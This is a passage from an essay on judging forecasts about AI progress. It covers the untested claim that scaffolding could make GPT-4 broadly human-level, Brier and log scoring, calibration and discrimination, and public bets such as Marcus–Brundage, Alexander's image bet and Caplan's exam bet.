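Hardly anyone can run new attempts with GPT-4 now. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it shut down the March 2023 version on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the June 2023 version and GPT-4 Turbo for shutdown on 23 October. By mid-November OpenAI no longer listed those two as upcoming shutdowns, so they presumably closed on time. Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model, but nobody else can run a copy because OpenAI has never released GPT-4's weights.

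Only a success could have settled the original claim, and almost nobody can produce one any more. The claim will stay unproved and unrefuted unless OpenAI or a customer with special access decides to spend money on a model from 2023.

### Why better agents don't vindicate it

The performance of AI agents in late 2026 could easily make the commenter seem right. In July 2025, SWE-bench announced that a scaffold of only 100 lines of Python had scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, a time horizon of more than five hours. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, several hundred times GPT-4's figure.

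All of these agents use a language model inside a scaffold, so they support the broader idea that scaffolded language models could become very capable. But the commenter's claim was about GPT-4, and none of these agents uses GPT-4 as its core model. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified with a scaffold called Agentless. A careless grader could credit that result to GPT-4 because the names are similar, but GPT-4o is a separate model from 2024.

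The scaffolds also seem to explain little of the progress. The 100-line program is far simpler than SWE-agent, and it did much better because it had a better model. In February, METR (2026) measured the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 to compare its default scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the specialised coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their models. Neither tool outperformed METR's scaffolds, one of which does little more than let the model take an action, show it the result and repeat.

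If the commenter had been right, the cheapest way to get these agents would have been to keep GPT-4 and improve the software around it. Instead, the companies spent enormous sums training new models. They may have had other reasons, but their spending suggests they didn't expect scaffolding alone to produce these agents.

### The best defence, and a reply

A defender of the claim could answer that hardly anyone seriously tried. Fowler had imagined a complex web of components that would take real effort to understand, and nobody built anything close to that around GPT-4 in 2023. Building one might have taken a good team years. But new models came out every few months, and switching to one often improved an agent more than months of work on the scaffold would have. A sensible engineer would therefore switch models instead of improving GPT-4's scaffold, even if a perfect scaffold for GPT-4 was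 possible.

Some evidence supports this view. SWE-agent achieved its gains with fairly ordinary tools and a limit of $4 per problem. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which some changes made after training, a category that includes scaffolding, improved performance as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in training computation would have. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 Turbo. In 12, the model kept repeating an action that had already failed, and in 8 it abandoned the task too early. A scaffold could plausibly catch both problems by detecting the repetition and forcing a different approach, or by rejecting an unfinished answer.

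The lack of a success counts more heavily against the claim the more likely people were to find the right scaffold if it existed. Someone who first gave the claim a 60% probability should still give it about 55% if they think people had only a 20% chance of finding such a scaffold by now, and they can go on making the same prediction. If they think the chance was 90%, they should drop to about 13%. Two people can disagree this much about the same three years without a success just because they disagree about how hard anyone looked.

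The failed attempts also show how far short GPT-4 fell. It failed half the time on software tasks that take a person four minutes. Stopping it from repeating itself would have removed one kind of failure, but the model would still have had to find an action that worked. In 6 of the 31 runs, the main problem was faulty reasoning or arithmetic, and most of the remaining failures were bad plans.

Long tasks make this harder. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, it gets through 100 steps without a mistake only about 13% of the time, so the scaffold has to find and fix the mistakes. Voyager could do this because the game showed whether a plan had worked, and tests can do the same for code. Much office work gives no such signal. A scaffold can prompt GPT-4 to check its own work, which sometimes helps, but it then relies on the same model that missed the mistake to find it.

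The defence gives little reason to think the claim is true, though it shows that nobody has refuted it and makes a good point about effort. For the commenter to be right, a scaffold had to make GPT-4 about as good as a person at most intellectual work. People did build scaffolds that made it several times better, but each was built for one kind of task. Voyager's was for playing Minecraft and SWE-agent's was for repairing Python projects, and neither could have done the other's task. People supplied much of the generality by designing a new scaffold each time.

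### Verdicts

The benchmark question resolves NO. It requires solving half of SWE-bench, and GPT-4 Turbo with SWE-agent solved 12.47%, even though it was trained more recently and had a longer context window than the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Other scaffolds may have done somewhat better, but not enough to come close to half.

The time-horizon question also resolves NO, and the result does not depend on the exact threshold. Even with a threshold of 1.5 hours, the time METR measured for its own human testers, GPT-4's 3.5 minutes would fall short by a factor of about 26. METR's original estimate of 5.4 minutes would also give NO.

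The office question is void because no panel met before the deadline, and it would be hard to convene one now. GPT-4 would probably have passed the tasks that were mainly writing. It would probably have failed most of the tasks that took hours, involved several people or depended on noticing its own mistakes, and it seems unlikely that it would have passed 15 tasks on a fair list of 20.

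## Scoring probabilities and measuring calibration

Two of those three GPT-4 questions resolved NO, so anyone who gave probabilities for them in 2023 can now be scored. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Forecasters mostly use the Brier score and the log score.

### The Brier score and the log score

For a yes/no question, the Brier score is

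(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A person who gave the benchmark question 60% would score 0.36, and a person who gave it 10% would score 0.01. Saying 50% always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages worse than that would have done better to answer 50% to everything.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The person who put YES at 60% gave NO a probability of 40%, so their log score for a NO outcome is the natural logarithm of 0.4, or about −0.92. Log scores are never above zero, and a score closer to zero is better.

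| Stated probability | Brier if yes | Brier if no | Log if yes | Log if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.24 | 0.26 | −0.67 | −0.71 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.90 | −0.05 | −3.00 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |

The two rules differ most for people who are nearly certain. If someone raises a forecast from 95% to 99% and the event doesn't happen, their Brier score barely changes, but their log score gets about half as bad again. At 100% the log score is infinitely bad, and so is their average, however many later forecasts succeed. That is arguably fair to someone who claimed to be certain, but much less fair if the question resolved on a technicality. The Metaculus and Manifold questions show that AI questions have plenty of technicalities, so the Brier score is probably the safer choice when the criteria are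 messy. However, it is nearly useless for comparing small probabilities. If an event happens after one person gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.998, although the first person thought it ten times as likely.

### Why honesty pays

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), who worked at the US Weather Bureau, complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well under the existing grading systems than to predict the weather. He wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by gaming it.

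To see why this one works, suppose a forecaster privately believes that an event has probability q but announces p. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)². Otherwise the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which multiplies out and rearranges to

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The other part, (p − q)², is the squared difference between the stated probability and the believed one, and it is zero only when p = q. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely can expect a score of 0.24 if they say 60%, 0.33 if they say 90%, and 0.40 if they say 100%.

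*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule "strictly proper" if forecasters can get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. The log score is also strictly proper, but many sensible-looking rules are not. Suppose a contest measured the gap between the probability and the outcome, without squaring it. Someone who believes 60% would expect a gap of 0.48 by saying 60% and only 0.40 by saying 100%, so people would have a reason to exaggerate.

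Gneiting and Raftery showed how the choice of score matters in practice, using 16,015 records of forecast and actual air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. They asked how much uncertainty to put around each forecast, starting from the spread among five runs of a weather model. That spread was too narrow, since the actual errors were about 1.55 times as large. Four proper scores were best when the spread was widened by factors of 1.6 to 2.4. An improper score, equal to the probability density at the observed pressure, was best when the spread was shrunk to a twentieth of its size, giving a false impression of near-certainty.

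The proof assumes that forecasters want the best average score, but people who forecast AI in public often want something else. A commentator who says 95% and turns out right may become famous, while a miss is soon forgotten. Similarly, in a single-prize contest with hundreds of entrants, honest forecasts are unlikely to finish first, so a contestant who cares only about winning should push some answers towards 0% or 100% and hope to get lucky.

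### Calibration and discrimination

An average Brier score mixes together two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't. The meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out in 1973 how to separate them, and *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) writes Murphy's result in modern terms:

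average Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

To calculate these, a grader groups all the forecasts with the same stated probability and finds what share of the events in each group happened. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and that share. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, or base rate. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, so it depends on the questions and not on the forecaster.

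Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe forecast the same 100 AI events, and 40 of them happen. Ana says 40% every time. Ben says 70% for 50 of the events, of which 35 happen, and 10% for the other 50, of which 5 happen. Chloe splits the events into the same two groups as Ben but says 95% for the first and 5% for the second.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
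| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Chloe | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but Ana's forecasts don't indicate which events are more likely to happen. Chloe is badly overconfident and still scores clearly better than Ana. Good calibration is therefore less impressive than it sounds, at least without some evidence of discrimination. Ana did need to know the base rate, which in AI is often hard to guess beforehand, but a rough guess would have scored almost as well. Saying 35% every time would have scored 0.2425.

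Brier's data included a forecaster who could clearly tell wet days from dry ones but gave the wrong probabilities. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained only half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more, and 7% of the time when the stated chance was under 20%.

That kind of error is fairly easy to fix. Zhu and Ebert, who work on weather prediction, point out that a statistical correction can always repair calibration in principle but can't improve discrimination. A reader who knows Chloe's record can treat her "95%" as 70% and get forecasts as good as Ben's, but no such correction would do the same for Ana's. So an overconfident AI forecaster who is usually right about what will come next may be more useful than a cautious one who says 40% to everything, as long as the record is long enough to show how much to discount the stated probabilities.

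Two people's scores are also hard to compare unless they answered the same questions, as Gneiting and Raftery warn. A sceptic might list 100 spectacular things AI could do next year and give each a 5% chance. If five happen, the sceptic's Brier score is 0.0475, which looks far better than Ben's 0.15. But the sceptic discriminated no better than Ana did, and the score is low because the sceptic chose easy questions.

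Forecasters often correct for this with a skill score, which for Brier scores is

1 − (forecaster's score ÷ score from always stating the base rate).

The sceptic's skill score is 0 and Ben's is about 0.38. Brier printed ten actual rain forecasts whose skill score works out at about 0.55. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper, so forecasters are no longer strictly guaranteed their best expected score by reporting their true probabilities. Murphy showed that, for the skill score based on the Brier score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

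### How little one forecast shows

None of this helps much with a single forecast. Suppose an optimist gives 55% to a claim like the one about GPT-4, a sceptic gives it 10%, and the event doesn't happen. The optimist gave that outcome a 45% chance and the sceptic gave it 90%, so the evidence favours the sceptic by only two to one.

This is weak evidence. A reader who had trusted the two equally should now think the sceptic's number twice as likely to have been the better one. A reader who had trusted the optimist three times as much should still favour the optimist, by three to two. If the event had happened, the evidence would have favoured the optimist by 0.55 to 0.10, or 5.5 to one, because the sceptic had thought it unlikely.

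The Brier scores here, 0.30 for the optimist and 0.01 for the sceptic, can give the false impression that the sceptic's forecast was thirty times better. The log scores are −0.80 and −0.11. They differ by 0.69, the natural logarithm of two, which means the outcome favours the sceptic's forecast by a factor of two. Gneiting and Raftery explain that the difference between two log scores is always the logarithm of the ratio by which the evidence favours one forecast over the other. The statistician I. J. Good, who pointed this out in 1952, called the difference the weight of evidence.

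The result depends heavily on the optimist's number. If the optimist had said only "more than 50%", as the LessWrong commenter did, and meant 51%, a NO would favour the sceptic by 1.8 to one. If the optimist had meant 95%, the ratio would be 18 to one. A forecaster who says only "more than 50%" can claim to have meant 95% if the event happens and 51% if it doesn't.

The ratio also compares two probabilities rather than the theories of AI behind them. Two people could agree completely about how much scaffolding adds to a language model and still give probabilities of 55% and 30%, because they disagree about how many engineers will try. A miss counts against the view behind a forecast only to the extent that the view required a probability near 55%.

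### How the evidence adds up

Over several independent questions, the ratios multiply. If the optimist gives each of ten events a 55% chance, the sceptic gives each 10%, and only one happens, the evidence favours the sceptic by about 93 to one. Each of the nine failures favours the sceptic by two to one, which multiplies to 512 to one, and the one success divides that by 5.5. Ten questions more or less settle which of them to listen to on that sort of question.

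Most disagreements are smaller. Suppose one forecaster says 70% on every question, another says 60%, and the events happen 70% of the time. On average, the evidence takes about 140 questions to favour the better forecaster by twenty to one.

Checking one person's calibration also takes patience. If a forecaster makes n independent forecasts at probability p and is perfectly calibrated, the share that comes true will typically differ from p by about

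√(p(1 − p)/n)

which is the standard error. For 70% forecasts, this is about 10 percentage points with 20 forecasts and about 5 with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many forecasts.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 20 forecasts at 70% could easily have anywhere from 10 to 18 come true. There is about an 11% chance that 11 or fewer would, so it would be premature to call a forecaster overconfident for getting 11 out of 20, or 55%. With 55 out of 100, the corresponding chance is only about 0.1%, which would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

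Even 100 forecasts may be too few to check calibration, because hardly anyone says 70% every time. If a forecaster spreads them evenly over ten different probabilities, each has only ten forecasts, and the standard error at 70% rises to about 14 points. Very confident forecasts are even harder to check. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 20 independent forecasts at 95% has a 36% chance of getting them all right, so getting them all right doesn't show that the forecaster should have said 99%.

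Public records of AI forecasts grow slowly. Benaich's State of AI Report has one of the longer records, with 78 predictions since 2018, of which 69 have been graded. At about nine predictions a year, reaching a hundred takes more than a decade, and by then the field and perhaps the forecasters have changed. Other lists are shorter. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), for example, scores ten forecasts for 2026 by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

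### Why a hundred AI forecasts may be worth ten

These calculations assume that events are independent, but AI results are not, because the same few causes, such as the overall pace of progress, drive most of them. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% to 71.7%. The same announcement raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from about 2% to roughly 25%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which analyses a survey by the AI Digest. Someone who had forecast slow progress on both tests would have missed badly on both for the same reason.

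Progress can also be slower than forecast. AI 2027 is a detailed scenario, published in 2025, of how AI might develop over the following years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a review by the scenario's creators, found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, something due after 12 months arrives after about 18. A grader who marked each date separately could record many misses, though most of them might come from a single mistake about speed. If the pace had been right, many hits would likewise have been evidence of little more than one correct judgment about speed.

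Statisticians have a simple formula for the damage. If every pair of forecasts at the same probability has a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, then n forecasts are worth only about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nobody knows the right value of ρ for AI questions, and it surely varies, but even a modest 0.1 makes a huge difference. A hundred forecasts are then worth about nine, and the standard error for a set of 70% forecasts is 15 points instead of 5. That is worse than 20 independent forecasts would give. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, since even a million of them would be worth no more than ten.

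Multiplying the ratios is also misleading when the events are correlated. Suppose the optimist and the sceptic disagree about ten events, with 55% against 10% on each, and none happens. If the events are independent, the evidence favours the sceptic by 1,024 to one. If all ten depend on whether one new model is good, so that either all of them happen or none do, the ratio is only two to one. The two NO verdicts on GPT-4 are correlated too. The model did badly on SWE-bench and had a short time horizon largely because it wasn't very good at long software tasks, so the verdicts shouldn't count as two independent misses.

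A forecaster can build a more informative record by asking about things with different causes, such as export controls, robots and court rulings on copyright, which won't all move together when a lab releases a strong model. Forecasting in several different years also helps, because each year brings new surprises. If nearly all the misses in an existing record came from expecting AI advances too soon, the forecaster probably made one mistake about the pace of progress, which may be easy to correct. Misses in both directions suggest more general overconfidence.

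### Ranges instead of probabilities

Many questions about AI have a number or a date as the answer, so a forecaster can respond with a range. Counting how often the answer falls inside a forecaster's 90% ranges is a simple test of calibration, but it is easy to cheat. On ten questions about percentages, a forecaster could answer "0 to 100" nine times and give an absurd range once, and would be scored as perfectly calibrated.

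Gneiting and Raftery recommend a score that takes width into account. For a 90% range it is

width + 20 × (distance by which the answer falls outside the range)

and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster says that an AI will score between 60 and 80 on a test, and it scores 85. The cost is 20 + 20 × 5 = 120, slightly worse than the 100 it would have cost to say "0 to 100". A range of 70 to 90 would have cost only 20.

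The factor of 20 gives forecasters a reason to report the range they actually believe has a 90% chance of containing the answer. Raising the top of the range by one point always adds one to the penalty, but it subtracts 20 if the answer lies above the range. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the forecaster sees more than a 5% chance of an answer above the range. The same reasoning applies to the bottom, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side.

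A forecasting method can produce narrow ranges that are right often enough and still perform poorly. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts from each of three methods, and all three methods' 95% ranges contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest ranges on average still scored worse than the standard one (10.64 against 9.55, where lower is better), because its ranges shrank to a single point exactly when the outcome was most uncertain.

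Respondents to Carlini's 2024 survey seem to have made their ranges much too narrow. One question asked what share of participants in a well-known programming contest the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat. In February 2025, before the answers could be graded, Carlini (2025) found in *AI forecasting retrospective* that at most half of the respondents could be right, whatever the result.

Carlini could see that the group was overconfident without waiting for the contest, because the respondents' ranges didn't overlap enough. If one person says 20 to 50 and another says 60 to 90, no result can fall in both ranges. Similarly, in a large group, if no possible answer lies inside more than half of the ranges, then at most half of the respondents can be right, whatever the answer turns out to be. Their average chance of being right is therefore at most 50%, well below the 90% they had claimed.

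The method doesn't identify which respondents were overconfident. Some may have given sensible ranges, and anybody who wrote "0 to 100" was certain to be right. Some ranges may also have been too narrow through carelessness, since answers were anonymous by default and a sloppy range carried no penalty. But Carlini found the same overconfidence across all the questions, and thought it affected both people who expect AGI soon and people who think language models will never be useful.

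Carlini doesn't appear to have published a grading since, which would show which way the group erred. Carlini already suspected that OpenAI's o3 had beaten at least 90% of the participants, which would have put the answer above many people's ranges.

Experts haven't always been this overconfident. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a survey of AI experts from about six years before ChatGPT. For each milestone, the experts had named the years by which it had a 10% and a 90% chance of arriving, which together give an 80% range. Only one milestone had fallen outside its range. However, grading date ranges early can make the forecasts look better than they are, because it catches milestones that arrived before their range began but not those that will arrive after it ends. For some AI milestones, the end of the range may be decades away.

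Carlini responds to overconfidence by keeping "very wide error bars". In March 2025, Carlini wrote in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that it wouldn't be surprising if language models outperformed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if they just got better and cheaper in ordinary ways. That seems a reasonable reaction to the survey, but it is hard to score because it is consistent with giving the first outcome either an 80% or a 20% chance.

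## Bets between named people

An offer to bet would have narrowed down what Carlini meant. At even odds, someone who gives an event an 80% chance should want to bet on it, and someone who gives it a 20% chance should want to bet against it, so the side Carlini chose would have shown which probability was closer to his own.

### What accepting a bet reveals

Suppose a person stakes an amount S to win W if an event happens, and gives the event probability q. On average they expect to make

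qW − (1 − q)S.

Setting this to zero and solving for q gives the break-even probability, b:

b = S / (S + W)

A bettor's break-even probability, b, is their stake divided by the sum of both stakes. Someone who risks $100 to win $300 breaks even at 25%. If a bettor risks S to win W and has probability q of winning, their expected profit is (q − b)(S + W), so each percentage point by which q exceeds b adds 1% of the combined stakes.

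If two people bet because both expect to profit, the one betting on the event must think its probability is above the break-even probability b, and the opponent must think it is below. The bet doesn't show how far from b either estimate is. If a person risks $100 to win $300, b is 25%, so someone who gives the event 26% would expect to profit, and so would someone who gives it 99%. To learn more, the opponent would have to offer worse and worse odds until the person refused, and hardly anybody does that in public.

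A refusal to bet reveals even less, because people have many reasons to decline. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000* (June 2022), Wadhwa and Marcus publicly offered Musk a bet on where AI was heading. Musk never accepted. He may have doubted his own forecast, or he may have had no interest in a sum that was tiny next to his fortune.

### Ten tasks at ten to one

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

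Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%, while Marcus needs only about a 9% chance. The bet is therefore strong evidence that Brundage was very confident, but almost no evidence about Marcus's confidence, because he should have accepted whether he thought his chance of winning was 10% or 99%. The two rightly warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

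According to a footnote, both men pledged to donate their own stakes whoever wins, so the bet only decides who chooses the charities. Brundage would gain control of Marcus's $2,000 by winning and lose control of his own $20,000 by losing, so his break-even probability is still 91%. But if he would be nearly as happy with Marcus's choice of charity, he has little at stake, and the publicity could matter more to him than the odds.

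By the end of 2025, AI hadn't come close. Marcus counted at most four solved tasks and possibly none. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, thought that AI could perhaps do the reading task, but not any four. Those counts are now a year old, and the picture looks much better for Brundage:

| Task | Prospects as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, explain its plot and know when to laugh | Fair, though it takes more than reading |
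| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Good |
| Write engaging obituaries and short biographies with no invented facts | Good, if software checks each fact |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Good for simple games, unclear for long ones |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Good, since software can look up every case |
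| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Fair |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | Doubtful |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Doubtful |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Arguable |
| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check | Good |

These are rough judgements, and the evidence behind them is uneven. For games, the best evidence is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on it in one of its two harnesses, and the bet allows some tailoring to each task. For code, the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours, which seems more than long enough, but that figure is based on a 50% success rate and the bet requires reliability.

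The discovery task has changed most. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) reported in June that an OpenAI model had solved an open mathematics problem. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at the company, said it was a general model that had not been tuned for mathematics and that it worked without human input. In January, Cotra had predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By August, as *Hurtling through 2026* recounts, Cotra had concluded that this forecast had clearly failed, then looked more closely and found the case more ambiguous. AI's results in mathematics have grown more impressive since, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges may have to decide whether a great proof counts as a scientific discovery.

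Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so AI must succeed at one or more of the books, the screenplays and the discoveries for him to win. If the other seven tasks were certain and these three were independent, each of the three would still need about a 55% chance for Brundage to have a 91% chance of winning. If AI also failed one of the seven, he would need two of the three, and each would need a chance of about 81%. Even now, such chances seem too high for a Pulitzer-calibre novel, so Brundage probably gave Marcus excellent odds, though Brundage could still win.

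A panel that both men accept will settle the bet, but it hasn't ruled yet. The judges must decide whether a task is technically feasible with modest resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried it. This avoids the problem with the GPT-4 questions, whose answers depended on whether anyone had built the right scaffold, but it means the panel may have to rule on a novel that hasn't been written.

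In February 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that even impressive performance on individual tasks isn't enough to establish general intelligence. But Marcus agreed in the bet that success on eight of its tasks would be strong evidence of generality. If Brundage wins, Marcus can still deny that AGI has arrived, but he can't easily dismiss the result.

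### A crash that both sides wanted to bet on

Readers usually have to guess how far each bettor's own probability is from the break-even probability. Remmelt and Marcus (an experienced market trader, not Gary Marcus) published theirs in 2025 in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. They agreed that Remmelt would receive $25,000 if the AI market crashed by the end of 2026 and pay $5,000 if it didn't.

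The break-even probability is 5,000 / 30,000, or 16.7%. Remmelt put the chance of winning at about 25% and the trader put it at about 4%, so both expected to gain:

- Remmelt: (0.25 − 0.167) × $30,000 = $2,500
- The trader: (0.167 − 0.04) × $30,000 = $3,800

They couldn't both be right about the probability, but both were right to bet, given what they believed.

Remmelt later lowered the estimate to 1 in 8, at which Remmelt would lose $1,250 on average. Remmelt said so openly, praised the trader's reasoning and kept to the bet. This shows why an old bet is poor evidence of what someone believes now. A reader who saw only the terms would still think Remmelt gave a crash at least a 16.7% chance.

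For the bet to count a crash, at least two of these things had to happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 and was earning at a rate of at least $20 billion a year by early 2026, so it needed about a month to pass the 2026 threshold. Anthropic reported $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than 40 times its full-year threshold. Two of the three conditions had become impossible to meet by about February, so Nvidia's revenue no longer mattered. The trader asked for payment in the spring.

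Remmelt lost badly, but the result is weak evidence against his view. He expected a crash by 2029, not 2026, and thought it would most plausibly hit investment while customers kept paying for subscriptions. He had wanted criteria based on investment, but the trader worried that tariffs or interest rates could trigger those, so they settled on revenue. Remmelt had also asked for long odds and saw the criteria as part of what he gave up to get them. Under the revenue criteria, he could have lost even if the kind of crash he thought most likely had happened in time.

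### Bets on pictures and exams

In June 2022, image generators could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when the user asked for it on the fox. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expected a few months of research to fix this. A reader called Vitor thought truly solving it was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a human-level AI.

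In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander describes a bet with Vitor, at $100 each, on five image prompts, such as a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. On 1 June 2025 the best available model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one image was right in every detail. Neither gave a probability, so the even odds imply only that Alexander put his chance of winning above 50% and Vitor put it below. The terms were fairly generous to Alexander, since he could win even if 47 of the 50 images were wrong.

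Three months later, Alexander claimed victory because he judged that Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Readers objected, and professional labellers at Surge AI accepted only the cat. The bell on the llama's tail was closer to a globe, and the farmer didn't look much like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

In January 2024 the labellers accepted images for two of the five prompts, one fewer than Alexander needed to win. By his count, a newer version of Imagen produced acceptable images for three that December, but he had lost touch with Surge and had no one to grade them. On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT 4o got all five right on the first try. The writer Gwern, whom the original terms had named as judge, agreed that Alexander had won. The ball was arguably not quite red, but Gwern put this down to the yellow tint of the whole picture.

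Without outside graders, Alexander would have claimed the money almost three years early, on pictures that Surge scored at one out of five. He seems to have been sincere. People often see the details they hope to find in a picture, such as a bell, so even a friendly $100 bet benefits from a judge.

Alexander's account ends with a request for the $100 and includes no concession from Vitor. Vitor could point out that 4o failed a harder prompt that Alexander tried, which included a fox, a raven, a key, a basketball and a newspaper headline. But Vitor was wrong to call the original problem AI-complete, since a model that few people would call human-level solved it within three years.

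The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar bet about exams in January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm. Caplan thought that at least 95% of new technologies are greatly oversold, and he had won 24 bets in a row, according to *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, by his opponent, Matthew Barnett. Barnett, who studied AI trends at Epoch AI, bet him $500 at even odds. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, Barnett wins if, by 30 January 2029, an AI of his choice gets at least an A− on five of Caplan's six most recent midterms, with one attempt at each. Caplan marks the papers himself, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok.

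Two months later GPT-4 took the exam on which ChatGPT had got a D. It scored 73 out of 100, an A and the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan first suspected that his blog post had got into the training data, but he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 then came top in an exam for a completely new course.

Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he had expected AI to earn a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each of six exams has an independent 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five As is 7/64, or about 11%, far below the bet's break-even point of 50%. After GPT-4's result, Caplan put his own chance of winning at 10–15%, which implies that he now expected an A about nine times out of ten. He admitted that relying on base rates had failed, but he didn't concede, because he might still win by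 luck and inflation was reducing the real value of what he would owe.

### Bets on benchmarks and an olympiad

Barnett had been on the slow side himself less than a year earlier. In April 2022 a LessWrong post claimed a better than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability in three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded by offering to bet up to $1,000 that at most one of seven things would happen:

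- a model scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam;
- a lab trains one model with more than 10³⁰ operations or on hardware worth $1 billion;
- a model scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator;
- a model solves over 80% of the hardest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark;
- an AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO);
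- a robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at about human speed;
- Tesla's self-driving software makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds for the start of 2026. For the start of 2030, the other side had to risk $3 for every $1 it could win, so it needed at least a 75% chance of winning. One reader pointed out that someone could believe the original post and still sensibly refuse, because the scenario in the post had a stated probability of only a bit over 30%. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. Both points are fair, but the 2030 odds were weak evidence of disagreement, because Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning to offer them.

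The number of milestones also made Barnett and Besiroglu more likely to lose. If each of the seven had an independent 30% chance of being met by 2026, the chance of at least two being met would be about 67%, so they would probably have lost even though they thought each event unlikely. To break even at even odds, they needed each milestone's chance to be no more than about 23%. Metaculus's question on weakly general AI has the opposite problem, since it requires success on every test.

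Two people accepted the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023, nearly three years before the earlier deadline, because he thought that even if he won, it would probably be on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded in December 2023, and both paid.

He also reviewed each milestone and found poor reasoning behind almost all of them. He had thought guessing would score 20% on MMLU, when it scores 25%. He estimated that about 80% of the MATH problems needed only routine methods. APPS had such weak checks that incorrect programs could pass. The only milestone he still felt good about was the dishwashing robot. Three years after the offer, the robot and Tesla milestones were reportedly the only two that had not been met.

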